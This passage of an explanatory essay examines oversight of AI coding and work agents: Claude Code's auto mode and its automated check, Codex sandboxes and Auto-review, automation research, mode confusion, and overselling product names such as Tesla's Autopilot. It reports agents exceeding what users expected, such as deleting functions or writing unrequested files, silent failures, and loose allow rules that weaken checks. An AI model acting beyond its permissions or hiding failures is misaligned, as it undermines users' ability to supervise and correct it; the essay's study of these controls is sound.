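The agent's own questions make up for some of this. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster than users' interruptions did. It stopped itself most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to request approval before an action. This is weak evidence that the agent asks when it should, because an agent that stopped at random would also ask more often on complex tasks if they took more steps. Anthropic also warns that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask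 unnecessary questions.

The study came out in February 2026, when Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automated check as an optional setting. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The 20% and 40% figures therefore describe people who chose to give up approvals, most of them after some practice. Users who start in auto mode today haven't made that choice or spent 50 sessions learning what the agent tends to get wrong, and the February data can't show whether they will learn to interrupt it.

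### Why watching is hard

Anthropic describes effective oversight as "being in a position to intervene when it matters". Research on older kinds of automation suggests that people find this harder as the machine does more.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control. Each experiment compared at least two *degrees of automation*. The degree is higher when the machine takes on later stages of a task, from gathering information to carrying out an action, or does more within a stage. Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment on each outcome and calculated how closely the ranking matched the degree of automation, from −1 (a perfect reversal) to +1 (a perfect match).

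More automation was associated with better performance while the machine was working (+0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34), and with poorer awareness of the situation (−0.29). Researchers call this pattern the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder. People also felt their workload was slightly lower with more automation, but the evidence for that was weaker.

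The harm was greatest when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In studies that included this step, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, though that figure is based on six studies at most. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people keep track of a situation partly by choosing what to do in it. A suggestion engine that recommends a refund takes over some of this choice, and an autonomous agent takes over all of it. The clerk who opens the log on Saturday then has to reconstruct 40 decisions she didn't make.

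Griffiths and colleagues compared two levels of automation with 204 students in an air traffic control simulation. For half of the students, the software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would come too close to each other (a conflict). For the other half, the software automatically moved one of the aircraft. Both versions missed 6 of 30 conflicts. Students with the more automated version were 12.1 seconds slower to resolve the conflicts it missed, but they resolved about as many.

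A delay of 12 seconds hardly matters when an agent is editing a document, but an agent that issues a refund every five seconds will make two more in that time. But the students had good reason to keep watching, because controlling the traffic was their only job and the software missed one conflict in five. A user has far less reason to watch an agent that makes one mistake in 200 steps. The students also missed more conflicts when their workload rose above their own average, so people who supervise an agent while doing other work may also miss more of its mistakes.

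People usually use an agent so that they can do other work. Drivers of highly automated cars can likewise turn to other tasks, but they are then less aware of the situation than people who drive manually, according to the review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014).

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because complex systems differ from simple ones in kind. Their doubt is a fair reason for caution about applying the correlations to AI agents. Many of the mistakes agents make also aren't urgent. A developer can review a night's code changes in the morning and discard them, whereas an air traffic controller has only a few minutes to act. The laboratory results are most relevant to jobs like the clerk's, where the harm happens while the agent is still working.

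### Coding with a copilot and with an agent

In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) directly compared the two ways of working. In April and May 2025, they had 20 students solve programming problems with GitHub Copilot, which the students used regularly, and with OpenHands, an agent none of them had tried before. Copilot completed code and suggested edits in a chat, but the students ran everything themselves, which put it somewhere between a suggestion engine and a copilot. OpenHands edited files, ran code and fixed errors by itself between the students' messages.

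Students produced a correct solution 60% of the time with OpenHands and 25% of the time with Copilot. Correct solutions took students an average of 12.5 minutes with OpenHands and 25.1 minutes with Copilot. The time comparison is less reliable because it excludes failed attempts, which made up three-quarters of the attempts with Copilot.

The time saved also depends on what counts as the student's time. With OpenHands, Chen and colleagues counted only the time between the agent's last action and its next one, when the student was reading the results and writing a new message. When they included the agent's working time, the average rose to 27.9 minutes. The agent therefore saves time only if the user does something else while it runs, which is also when she would need to be watching it.

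In a survey, 55% of the students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's. With so few people, the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), but the students' messages to the agent also suggest that they had trouble understanding what it had done. One asked whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. Another hadn't expected ten new files of more than 1,000 lines each. Students using Copilot ran the code themselves and saw it fail, and one said the bad code helped them understand the changes. Students using OpenHands tended to have the agent run the code, show them its changes and explain them, so they were relying on its report.

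All of them were new to agents, and both tools are now more than a year old. Current agents presumably solve more of these problems, but their users may not understand the solutions any better.

### Small errors over many steps

An agent can be very reliable at each step and still get something wrong in a long job. If each step has probability *p* of going wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an error rate of 0.5% and 100 steps, that is

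1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. For the 600 steps of the kettle job, it is about 95%. This counts only steps that go wrong by themselves. As Feng and colleagues warn, errors can also compound. If the agent looks up the wrong order, it may then carry out the payment perfectly and still pay the wrong amount.

If a check after each step finds and corrects a share *c* of the errors, the remaining error rate is 0.5% × (1 − *c*). The table includes the two catch rates from Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, 13.6% for the human testers and 89% for the automated check. Ordinary mistakes may be easier or harder to spot, so these rows are only illustrations.

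| Share of errors caught and corrected | Chance that at least one remains after 100 steps |
| --- | --- |
| None | 39% |
| 13.6% | 35% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 89% | 5% |

The checks would barely change the outcome if a person clicked through them as the testers did. As with approval prompts, the best place for a check is just before the payment, where the person can also catch mistakes from earlier steps.

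Real errors often aren't independent. Suppose the agent misreads the refund policy at the start of one job in 200, gets all 100 steps of that job wrong, and makes no other mistakes. The average error rate is still 0.5% per step. The chance of any error in a job falls from 39% with independent errors to 0.5%, but when an error does occur, every customer in that job gets the wrong refund.

The two patterns call for different checks. If the agent has misread the policy, the clerk can see it in any one refund, so she could stay on Friday until the first few have gone through. She would almost certainly miss scattered errors that way, because a randomly chosen step has only a 1 in 200 chance of being wrong. To catch those, the shop could have its payment software compare the amount and order number with its own records before every refund.

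## Permission modes: one product, several system types

A developer can use Claude Code as a copilot, then press Shift+Tab three times and leave it to work unattended as an autonomous agent. The program and model stay the same, and only the *permission mode* changes. This setting determines which actions run without a prompt and who reviews the rest.

A product's name is a poor guide to its system type. Most people know GitHub Copilot as a tool that completes lines of code, which makes it a suggestion engine. Since September 2026 it can also approve a colleague's code. If an administrator has switched this on, its approval counts towards the number a project requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The Claude name covers a similar range. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, also makes a background assistant called Claude Duet. It needs approval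 before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes a file, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background*. It won't move money between accounts even with approval.

### Three controls in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate controls for things that other products combine in a single mode. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three of them.

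The *sandbox* limits what Codex can access, and the operating system enforces those limits. In read-only mode, Codex can read files but needs approval to edit one or run a command. In workspace mode, it can also edit files in the project folder and run routine commands there. Full access removes the limits on files and the network.

The *approval policy* determines when Codex must stop and ask. Under "on request", it asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, while under "never" it doesn't ask.

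The *reviewer* answers those requests. The user is the reviewer by default, but she can assign this role to Auto-review, a separate Codex agent that decides whether a proposed action should run.

The sandbox limits the agent's agency, while the approval policy and the reviewer mostly determine its autonomy. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the agent keeps the same folders and network access. The user's job, however, changes a great deal. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Codex took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The other 720 needed review, and each would have interrupted a human reviewer. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused 7. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and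 stopped to ask the user in 3.

Codex has three sandboxes and three ways to handle approval requests: a person answers them, a model answers them, or nobody does. That makes nine combinations, not counting custom rules. The table places five of them on Feng and colleagues' scale. OpenAI doesn't use that scale, so the levels are estimates.

| Sandbox | When Codex asks | Who answers | Nearest level |
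| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only | Before any edit or command | The user | L1, but the agent may make the plan |
| Workspace | Before it leaves the folder or uses the internet | The user | L3 to L4 |
| Workspace | Before it leaves the folder or uses the internet | A reviewing model | L4 |
| Workspace | Never | Nobody | L5, but only inside one folder |
| Full access | Never | Nobody | Between L4 and L5 |

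Read-only mode fits L1 well if the developer only wants advice, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends it for chatting or planning without changes. If she lets the agent plan a repair and then approves each edit, she is approving every step of a plan she didn't make, which is the same problem as with the coding agent and the slow checkout page.

The workspace mode with a human reviewer is hard to place because its boundary depends on where an action happens, while L4's depends on how much the action matters. Codex can rewrite the shop's payment code without asking because the file is in the project folder, but it must ask before reading a public web page. Users therefore can't assume that nothing important has happened just because they haven't seen a prompt.

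An agent that never asks for approval but can only work in one folder resembles Feng and colleagues' calculator agent, with high autonomy and low agency. Classifying it as L5 makes it sound more dangerous than an L4 agent with access to the whole computer, though it can do much less damage. With full access and no prompts, Codex falls between L4 and L5. The user can still interrupt it and type a correction, which keeps it short of L5, but it doesn't have to consult the user before a consequential action, as a proper L4 agent would.

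The names of the options are also unreliable. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that OpenAI has removed the "full-auto" shortcut, which ran Codex without prompts but only inside the workspace, and so gave the agent less freedom than "full access". Vaughan also reports the end of the "untrusted" approval policy, under which Codex asked before running any command outside a trusted set.

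As of early September 2026, OpenAI still recommended "Ask for approval", the workspace mode with a human reviewer, for most tasks. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, explains that desktop users have to enable Auto-review or full access in the settings before either appears in the menu. Enabling one doesn't select it or change existing chats. The guide describes the same controls under two product names, "ChatGPT" in the desktop app and "Codex" in the terminal and the code editor.

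### How Claude Code's default changed

Claude Code used to stop before every file write and shell command (an instruction to the operating system). Anthropic called this default "purposefully conservative", then replaced it in stages with *auto mode*, which relies on the automated check instead.

| Date | What a user who had changed no settings got |
| --- | --- |
| Before March 2026 | A prompt for every file write and shell command |
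| 24 March | The same prompts, with auto mode as an option on Team plans |
| 10 July | The same prompts, with auto mode as an option for everyone |
| 14 August | Auto mode in new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| By late November | Auto mode on every plan, in recent versions for the terminal and Visual Studio Code |

In March, an administrator had to approve auto mode before a team could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, a change that extends it to many people who have never written code.

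In August, the setting stayed the same for users who had pinned a default or whose Team administrator had set one. Users who had chosen a different default themselves might be asked once whether to switch, and they could decline. Enterprise customers and those who used Claude through its API or a cloud provider kept their permission prompts for the time being.

Most of those exceptions have since gone. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, as of late November, lists auto mode as the starting mode for every plan and provider from version 2.1.283 of the software. Two colleagues on an Enterprise plan could therefore start in different modes if one of them hasn't updated. Prompts remain the default for organizations with a special configuration for US health-privacy law, for models that don't support auto mode, and for scripted runs with no mode set. The configuration files still call the old mode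 "default", even where auto mode is now the starting mode.

### What the automated check reviews

Auto mode first applies the user's own rules, which can allow particular commands, forbid them or require a prompt for them. Claude Code then lets through most file reads, along with edits inside the project folder. The automated check reviews most of what remains, such as shell commands, network requests and changes elsewhere on the computer. Unless the user has clearly authorized them, it blocks actions such as releasing code to customers, deleting cloud storage in bulk and merging a change that no human has approved.

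The list of actions that auto mode blocks can change while the mode keeps its name, so a developer's understanding of it can become outdated even if they change no settings. In March, Anthropic's examples of what the check would block included pushing code directly to "main", the shared version of a project. By November, Anthropic listed pushes to any branch of the current project, including the default one, as allowed, unless the branch's name marks it as a release target or the push contains something like a password.

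When the check blocks an action, Claude Code shows a notification, and Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user and waiting for an answer. Codex instead ends the current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, so a user who was away returns to find that the agent has stopped.

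Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without asking for clarification, although Claude still asks when the user's request depends on it. The change therefore goes beyond replacing the developer's approval with an automated check. The check can decide whether Claude may take an action, but it can't determine whether the developer would prefer a faster query or a cached page. With fewer clarifying questions to answer, the developer moves from consultant (L3) towards approver (L4) in Feng and colleagues' terms.

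The user can restore some control by typing a limit such as "don't push", which the check enforces until she lifts it. But the check rereads the limit from the conversation each time, so the limit may be lost if Claude Code drops that message when shortening a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

### Settings that users had already loosened

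By June 2026, many Claude Code users were skipping at least some permission prompts. Users started 25% of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed, and Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt.

Most of those rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that began with the name of a programming language, such as "python". Since a Python program can delete files or send data, allowing any Python command is nearly as permissive as allowing every shell command. These two groups account for almost all of the 49.5%. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, which would have brought it to about 58% by mid-August.

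Trębacz and colleagues report the same habit at OpenAI, where "a sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command that begins with "python". One configuration file permanently allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no restrictions.

We can't conclude from these figures that half of Claude Code's users were reckless. The 25% counts sessions rather than people, so someone who starts 30 sessions a day counts far more than someone who starts one. Help Net Security notes that developers generally bypass permissions in isolated environments, where a mistake can't spread. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, but that figure includes people who did so once, for a harmless command.

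The figures do show that configured autonomy had diverged from declared autonomy long before August. The documentation described a copilot that asked before each command, but a developer with a "python" rule had something closer to an autonomous agent. She may have created that rule months earlier with one click, while doing other work.

### When the task sets the type

In some products the user doesn't choose a mode. ChatGPT Agent, for example, has a single chat window, as Staufer and colleagues describe. The question "Which kettles are under $40?" gets an answer, while "Find me a kettle under $40 and get it here by Friday", typed in the same window, may send the agent to an online shop even though it doesn't contain the word "buy". The user would probably learn that the agent was placing an order from the approval prompt at checkout, but she might not know that it had already entered her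 address on three websites.

Claude has moved in the same direction. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026) describes conversations that start as ordinary chat and move to an isolated cloud workspace when a task needs code or files. Claude then returns the finished work for review. Anthropic left the feature off in existing organizations and planned to turn it on by default on 16 November. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* promises individual subscribers, "You keep the final say." That promise is easy to keep for a spreadsheet, which changes nothing until the subscriber uses it, but for an email it holds only if she sees the message before it is sent.

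HubSpot's Breeze is a different type of system during setup than in use. A business user creates an agent by filling in fields in a template. Staufer and colleagues place this stage at L1 to L3. Once she attaches the agent to a trigger, such as a change in a customer's record, it can run at L5.

Suppose the manager of the online shop builds a refund agent this way. She spends an afternoon watching it handle ten emails, corrects it twice, and is satisfied. Then she sets it to run whenever a new email arrives. The agent had seemed careful partly because she was checking its work, and she stopped checking when she switched on the trigger. The clerks who deal with the results didn't see the test and may know the agent only by its name. Breeze limits the damage somewhat, because its agents mostly act on a company's own databases and tools.

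### Mode confusion

Pilots had this kind of trouble with flight computers decades ago. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Nadine Sarter and David Woods describe *mode errors*, in which an operator loses track of which mode a machine is in and does something that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the active one. On the early Airbus A320, for example, pilots used the same knob to set a descent as an angle or as a speed. A pilot who meant to set a normal approach angle of 3.3 degrees could instead set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, which is roughly four times as steep.

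Sarter and Woods also point out that advanced automation can change modes without a command from the operator. Operators then have to notice changes they didn't make, and their typical mistake is failing to intervene.

Like the A320's knob, the Shift+Tab shortcut in Claude Code does different things depending on the system's state. In plan mode, Claude researches a task and proposes changes without editing the code. Pressing Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode, but if Claude has just finished a plan and is asking for approval, the same keys approve it and Claude starts editing. A developer who only meant to leave plan mode can therefore start the edits by accident if she presses Shift+Tab just after the request appears. Anthropic tells users to press Esc first if they want to leave without approving the plan.

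Other controls change the mode as a side effect. A prompt for a shell command can include an option that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode. Approving a plan can do the same. After repeated blocks bring the prompts back, approving the next action resumes auto mode, so a user who thinks she has allowed one command has also turned off the prompts that would have followed. These changes resemble the unannounced mode transitions that troubled pilots.

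Auto mode suspends broad rules like the developer's "python" rule so that the automated check can review the commands they cover. The rules return as soon as she leaves auto mode. If she switches to manual approval before delicate work, Claude can run Python programs with no prompt and no automated check. Although manual approval sounds safer, it gives her less protection for those commands than auto mode did.

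A status bar that shows the current mode is a sensible remedy, and Claude Code has one. It helps a user who glances at it and knows what each mode currently allows. It doesn't help much when the mode alone doesn't determine what the agent may do. For example, two accounts connected to the same app can have different permissions, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. The clerk could have the shop's mailbox set to ask before sending and her own set to send at once, and a single label for the session couldn't show both. Designers could show the permission on the action's button, which would read "send now, without asking" for her mailbox and "prepare for approval" for the shop's.

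### Does a new default change the promise?

Before the August change, Claude Code's original default promised users that no shell command would run until they agreed. Afterwards, the same program, started in the same way, ran most commands if a model did not block them. By the definitions used here, Claude Code's default mode had changed from a copilot to an autonomous agent.

Anthropic argues that replacing the permission prompts took away little because they already protected almost nobody. Users approved nearly every prompt, many had written rules that skipped them, and the company's paid testers let most dangerous commands through. This is a good argument about the average user, but the change affected different users in opposite ways.

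A developer who had a broad rule allowing "python" commands and had not chosen a mode gained protection, because commands that used to run without review are now reviewed. A developer who deliberately started every session with checks bypassed was largely unaffected, since Claude Code keeps a mode the user has explicitly chosen. The change therefore did least for these developers, who were taking the most risk. The developer most likely to be worse off is one who read her permission prompts and had never set a default mode because the existing one already did what she wanted. At most 38% of users had neither bypassed permissions nor clicked "don't ask again", and nobody has reported how many of them read the prompts carefully.

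Vonk (2026) had chosen auto mode in June and accepted the consequences. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, he sees the new default as a different matter because it also applies to everyone who never thought about it.

GitHub reached a similar conclusion about a smaller change. When it released Code Quality on 20 July 2026, turning the feature on also made Copilot review every proposed change to a project's main code. Users objected that adding a reviewer should be their choice. On 7 August, the day Anthropic announced its new default, GitHub (2026) reversed the change and turned off the automatic reviews in existing projects. GitHub's change was smaller because it only added an AI reviewer, whereas Anthropic's removed a human one. But extra comments annoy people immediately and a missing prompt is easy to overlook, so the complaints may reflect what users notice more than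 what matters to them.

Anthropic gave a week's public warning and put a notice in the product. In the terminal, the notice appears once, at the top of the first session that starts in auto mode, with a link to the documentation. In Visual Studio Code, it stays until the user dismisses it. The terminal notice seems too weak for a change of this size. A developer who starts a session and turns to answer a colleague can miss it, and nothing will interrupt her later to show that she did.

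It is also odd that Anthropic asked the users who had chosen a setting and only informed those who hadn't. People who have found the settings page can probably find it again, so the users who needed to be asked were those who relied on the original default.

If everybody were asked, many would click through the question as they click through prompts, and those who stayed on manual approval would keep their broad rules without the protection of the automated check. Still, a user answers this question only once, so it can't wear her out as 120 prompts a day would. For existing users, it is probably fairest to keep the old mode until they answer and suspend broad rules in both modes in the meantime. New users never received the old promise and can start in auto mode, as long as the product tells them what that mode does.

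The case for asking is stronger in the ordinary Claude apps. Anthropic says the data it published in August cover only Claude Code, where a developer can usually compare versions of a file and restore the old one. Someone who uses Claude for correspondence can't take back a sent email. A useful notice would tell the clerk, without mentioning auto mode, that from today the assistant may send some replies before she has seen them, and ask whether she wants to keep approving each one.

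## How names set expectations, and what happens when they oversell

A clerk who never opens the settings page and misses the notice about a new default still knows her product's name. A vendor is *overselling* when it claims more autonomy than the system has, and it can do this through the name. An oversold name causes harm in three stages. Someone forms a false belief about the product, the belief affects how closely she watches it or whether she buys it, and she loses something as a result. Most experiments on the first two stages concern cars, and most evidence of losses comes from regulators and courts.

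### Five names for the same level of automation

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, surveyed 2,005 American drivers by telephone to test how much they infer from a system's name alone (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). Interviewers gave each driver two of five names at random, without mentioning the brands, and asked which behaviours would be safe while each system was running. The names were Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, and Traffic Jam Assist, which both Audi and Acura used. All five systems were at Level 2 on SAE's scale, so the driver had to watch the road while using any of them.

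According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of people asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names. Autopilot also had the highest figure for every other behaviour in the survey, including texting and reading a book. Six percent thought they could safely nap with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems. Each name drew about 800 answers, so a gap of 15 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

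These beliefs had little to do with how the systems worked. Four of the five systems issued a warning when drivers took their hands off the wheel. The fifth, Super Cruise, used a camera to check that the driver was looking ahead. People were most willing to let go of the wheel with a system whose manual required them to hold it.

The survey can't separate the effect of the word "Autopilot" from that of Tesla's reputation. Many respondents had probably seen news about Autopilot and none about Driving Assistant Plus, which may explain some of the gap. The survey also measured what people said they would do in a car that few of them had driven.

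### One car under two names

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, avoided both problems by inventing two names and testing them on a real road. They recruited 90 drivers near Washington, DC, none of whom had driven a Level 2 car. Everyone drove the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, but the researchers covered the logos and told half the drivers the system was called "DriveAssist" and the other half "AutonoDrive".

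Each driver first learned about the system from a printed guide, a video or a demonstration on the road. The DriveAssist versions emphasized the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive versions emphasized what it could do and how much work it saved. A DriveAssist photograph showed a driver with her hands in her lap near the wheel, while the AutonoDrive photograph showed a driver smiling with her hands behind her head. The AutonoDrive video's narrator sounded energetic until he reached the limitations, which he read quickly in a flat voice. Neither version contained false information or left out anything important for safety.

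The drivers then used the system for about 31 miles of motorway, with a researcher in the passenger seat.

| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, early in the drive | 61% | 81% |
| The same, over all the sampled parts of the drive | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Knew after the drive that the system doesn't respond to cars alongside | 84% | 44% |
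| Knew after the drive that it doesn't respond to cars behind | 89% | 69% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 11% | 42% |

All but two of the 90 drivers knew that they could take their hands off the wheel but had to keep paying attention to the road. The AutonoDrive group understood their role as well as the others did, but they overestimated what the system could do. Before the drive, they were more confident than the DriveAssist group that it would avoid a collision in all eight situations on the questionnaire, such as a deer walking towards the lane. They were also more willing to eat or hold a phone while using it. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), which paid for the research, points out that many of them believed the system would avoid cars at the side, even though all the training materials explicitly said it couldn't.

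A person with these beliefs may intend to supervise the car and still not know when to take over. If another car drifts into her lane, she may wait for the system to react. The help desk clerk could make a similar mistake. She may know that she has to check the assistant's refunds, but assume from its name that it compares each photograph with the order, and so check only the amounts.

The experiment doesn't show how much the name contributed, because the name, the photographs and the tone of voice all changed together. They usually change together in real marketing too, since a company rarely gives a product an ambitious name and a modest brochure. But a regulator who renamed AutonoDrive and kept the photograph of the smiling driver might change very little. Also, taking your hands off the wheel wasn't misuse in this car, since Super Cruise allows it, although a driver with her hands behind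 her head needs longer to take the wheel.

To show how drivers' beliefs about a car can lead to danger, Singer and Jenness cite a German simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues. It used a Level 3 car, which drives itself but can ask the driver to take over. Some participants read an introduction meant to raise their trust in the car, and others read one meant to lower it. The first group looked away from the road more, intervened less when the car's driving became doubtful, reacted more slowly in an emergency, and were more likely to crash.

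### Whether experience corrects the belief

Using a system may not correct the false impression given by an oversold name. In Singer and Jenness's experiment, the AutonoDrive and DriveAssist groups differed significantly in all eight collision situations before the drive, but in only three afterwards. The gap narrowed because the DriveAssist group became more confident, not because the AutonoDrive group became less so. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly believed that the system would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%. The motorway was quiet and the system worked well, so the drivers had no reason to find out what it couldn't do.

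Exaggeration had the opposite effect in an earlier study of adaptive cruise control (a system that keeps a set distance from the car ahead). Singer and Jenness report that Beggiato and Krems gave 51 people one of three descriptions of the system: an accurate one, one that left out its problems, or one that added problems it didn't have. The participants then drove in a simulator three times over six weeks. Those who hadn't been told about the real problems trusted the system less after each drive and ended up trusting it less than either of the other groups did.

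These results probably differ because drivers who encounter the system's limits feel cheated, while those who never encounter them become bolder. In a later study by Beggiato and colleagues, drivers forgot limitations they had learned about in training if they never experienced them on the road.

Overselling an assistant is more dangerous when its mistakes are hard to notice. If it writes clumsy replies, the clerk sees its limits in the first ten minutes and stops using it. But an assistant that occasionally matches an email to the wrong order can look perfect for months, because a customer who receives too much money has no reason to complain.

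### Names for AI

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) found a similar disappointment in an experiment with a chat system, reported in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*. They changed only the metaphor that introduced the AI agent, such as a toddler, a teenager or an experienced butler, to vary how warm and how competent it sounded. All 260 participants chatted with a hidden human who didn't know which metaphor they had seen, so every version of the "AI" was equally able.

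Participants rated the agent more highly and were more willing to use it again when the metaphor describing it had suggested low competence. In a separate study by the same researchers, however, people were more eager to *try* an agent that sounded competent and warm. A company therefore has a commercial reason to oversell even if it loses some customers later, especially when customers pay in advance.

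Khadpe and colleagues varied how skilled the agent sounded, whereas "assistant", "copilot" and "autonomous agent" mostly describe who acts and who checks. Experiments that put those labels on identical software seem rare. A good one would give two groups of clerks the same refund software, called "Refund Assistant" for one group and "Autonomous Refund Agent" for the other, and count how many planted mistakes each group caught. Asking the clerks how much they trusted it would be easier but less useful, since Singer and Jenness's drivers answered correctly about their role and still had false beliefs about the car.

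Until somebody does this, the driving research is the best available guide. Some of its findings should apply to agents, because users of both cars and agents hear the name before they learn anything else, and they can't see the system's limits just by watching it succeed. The effects will probably differ in size, because a driver has one task and a view of the road, while an agent's user may have sent it to 20 websites she can't see. The agent's user can also often undo a mistake, which a driver can't.

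Names may also matter more for software than for cars, because users have little else to tell them what the product does. A driver who hears "Autopilot" already knows roughly what driving involves and which part of it a machine might take over, but someone who hears "AI agent" for the first time may have no idea whether it can log in to her bank account.

### What novices did with two agents

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025), whose participants were often unsure of their own role, also looked at what the industry promises. At first, it counted any product marketed as an "AI agent" as one. The researchers collected 102 such products for general users and sorted the advertised uses into three groups: operating other software, creating things such as slides, and research or advice. They didn't require the products to act on anything, and some mainly made recommendations.

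Shome and colleagues then recruited 31 people who had used chatbots but never an agent. Each person had 20 minutes per task to complete two tasks using OpenAI's Operator or a rival called Manus. The tasks were to plan a three-day holiday, make slides for a ten-minute talk, or decide how to spend $2,000 on personal development. The researchers chose tasks they had already confirmed the agents could do.

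Most participants got reasonable results and liked the agents. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, Operator averaged 89 for holidays and 70 for slides, and Manus averaged 78 and 91. But 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a suspected bot. With so few people, the true share of novices who would run into such errors could plausibly be between about 30% and 60%.

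Some users didn't notice these failures. Operator usually froze without an error message, and one participant said afterwards that they hadn't realized it was failing. Others blamed their own computer or their own mistakes. This kind of overselling is hard to detect because customers who blame themselves don't complain to the vendor. People also praised the agents after failed tasks, so a high satisfaction score is poor evidence that a product does what its label implies.

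Users' expectations of autonomy were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. When Operator needed someone to sign in to Google Slides, it asked the user to take over. Some thought it was asking them to make the slides themselves, and one complained that the agent was "throwing the job back at me". Others thought they had to give the agent instructions one step at a time, but it treated the first step as the whole task. One participant expected to have to supply source material and was delighted when the agent did all the research.

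The title contrasts the industry's aspirations with users' experience, but the comparison is loose. The marketing came from 102 products, while users tried only two, and neither was tested against its own advertisements. No group did the tasks without an agent. The results are good evidence that the word "agent" leaves novices unsure what will happen when they press enter, but weaker evidence that any particular company exaggerated. Both products will also have changed since the study.

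### Autopilot before a regulator

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses manufacturers and dealers, filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023 over advertising that began in May 2021. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla had used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and claimed that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves then and still couldn't in December 2025.

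After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge concluded that the names were misleading and broke state law. The judge wrote that the naming followed a "long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports. The DMV adopted these findings on 16 December. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars for 30 days, but the DMV put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend sales.

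Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, so neither suspension took effect, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The new name includes the driver's role, but "Full Self-Driving" still describes a car that needs no supervision.

Tesla also sued to reverse the decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026) quotes the company's argument that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that they don't make the car autonomous.

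Singer and Jenness's results partly support Tesla. Almost all their drivers understood that they had to keep watching the road, even when the system was called AutonoDrive, so plain statements about the driver's role can overcome a misleading name. But fewer than half of the AutonoDrive drivers knew that the system did not respond to cars alongside, although they had been told this in training. Drivers may therefore have learned from Tesla's disclaimers that they had to watch the road, but not which hazards the system would miss.

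The DMV's decision is a finding about advertising. It establishes that the names misled, but not that they caused any crash.

### Autopilot before a jury

A separate case in Florida concerned a crash in Key Largo on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone. He drove through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

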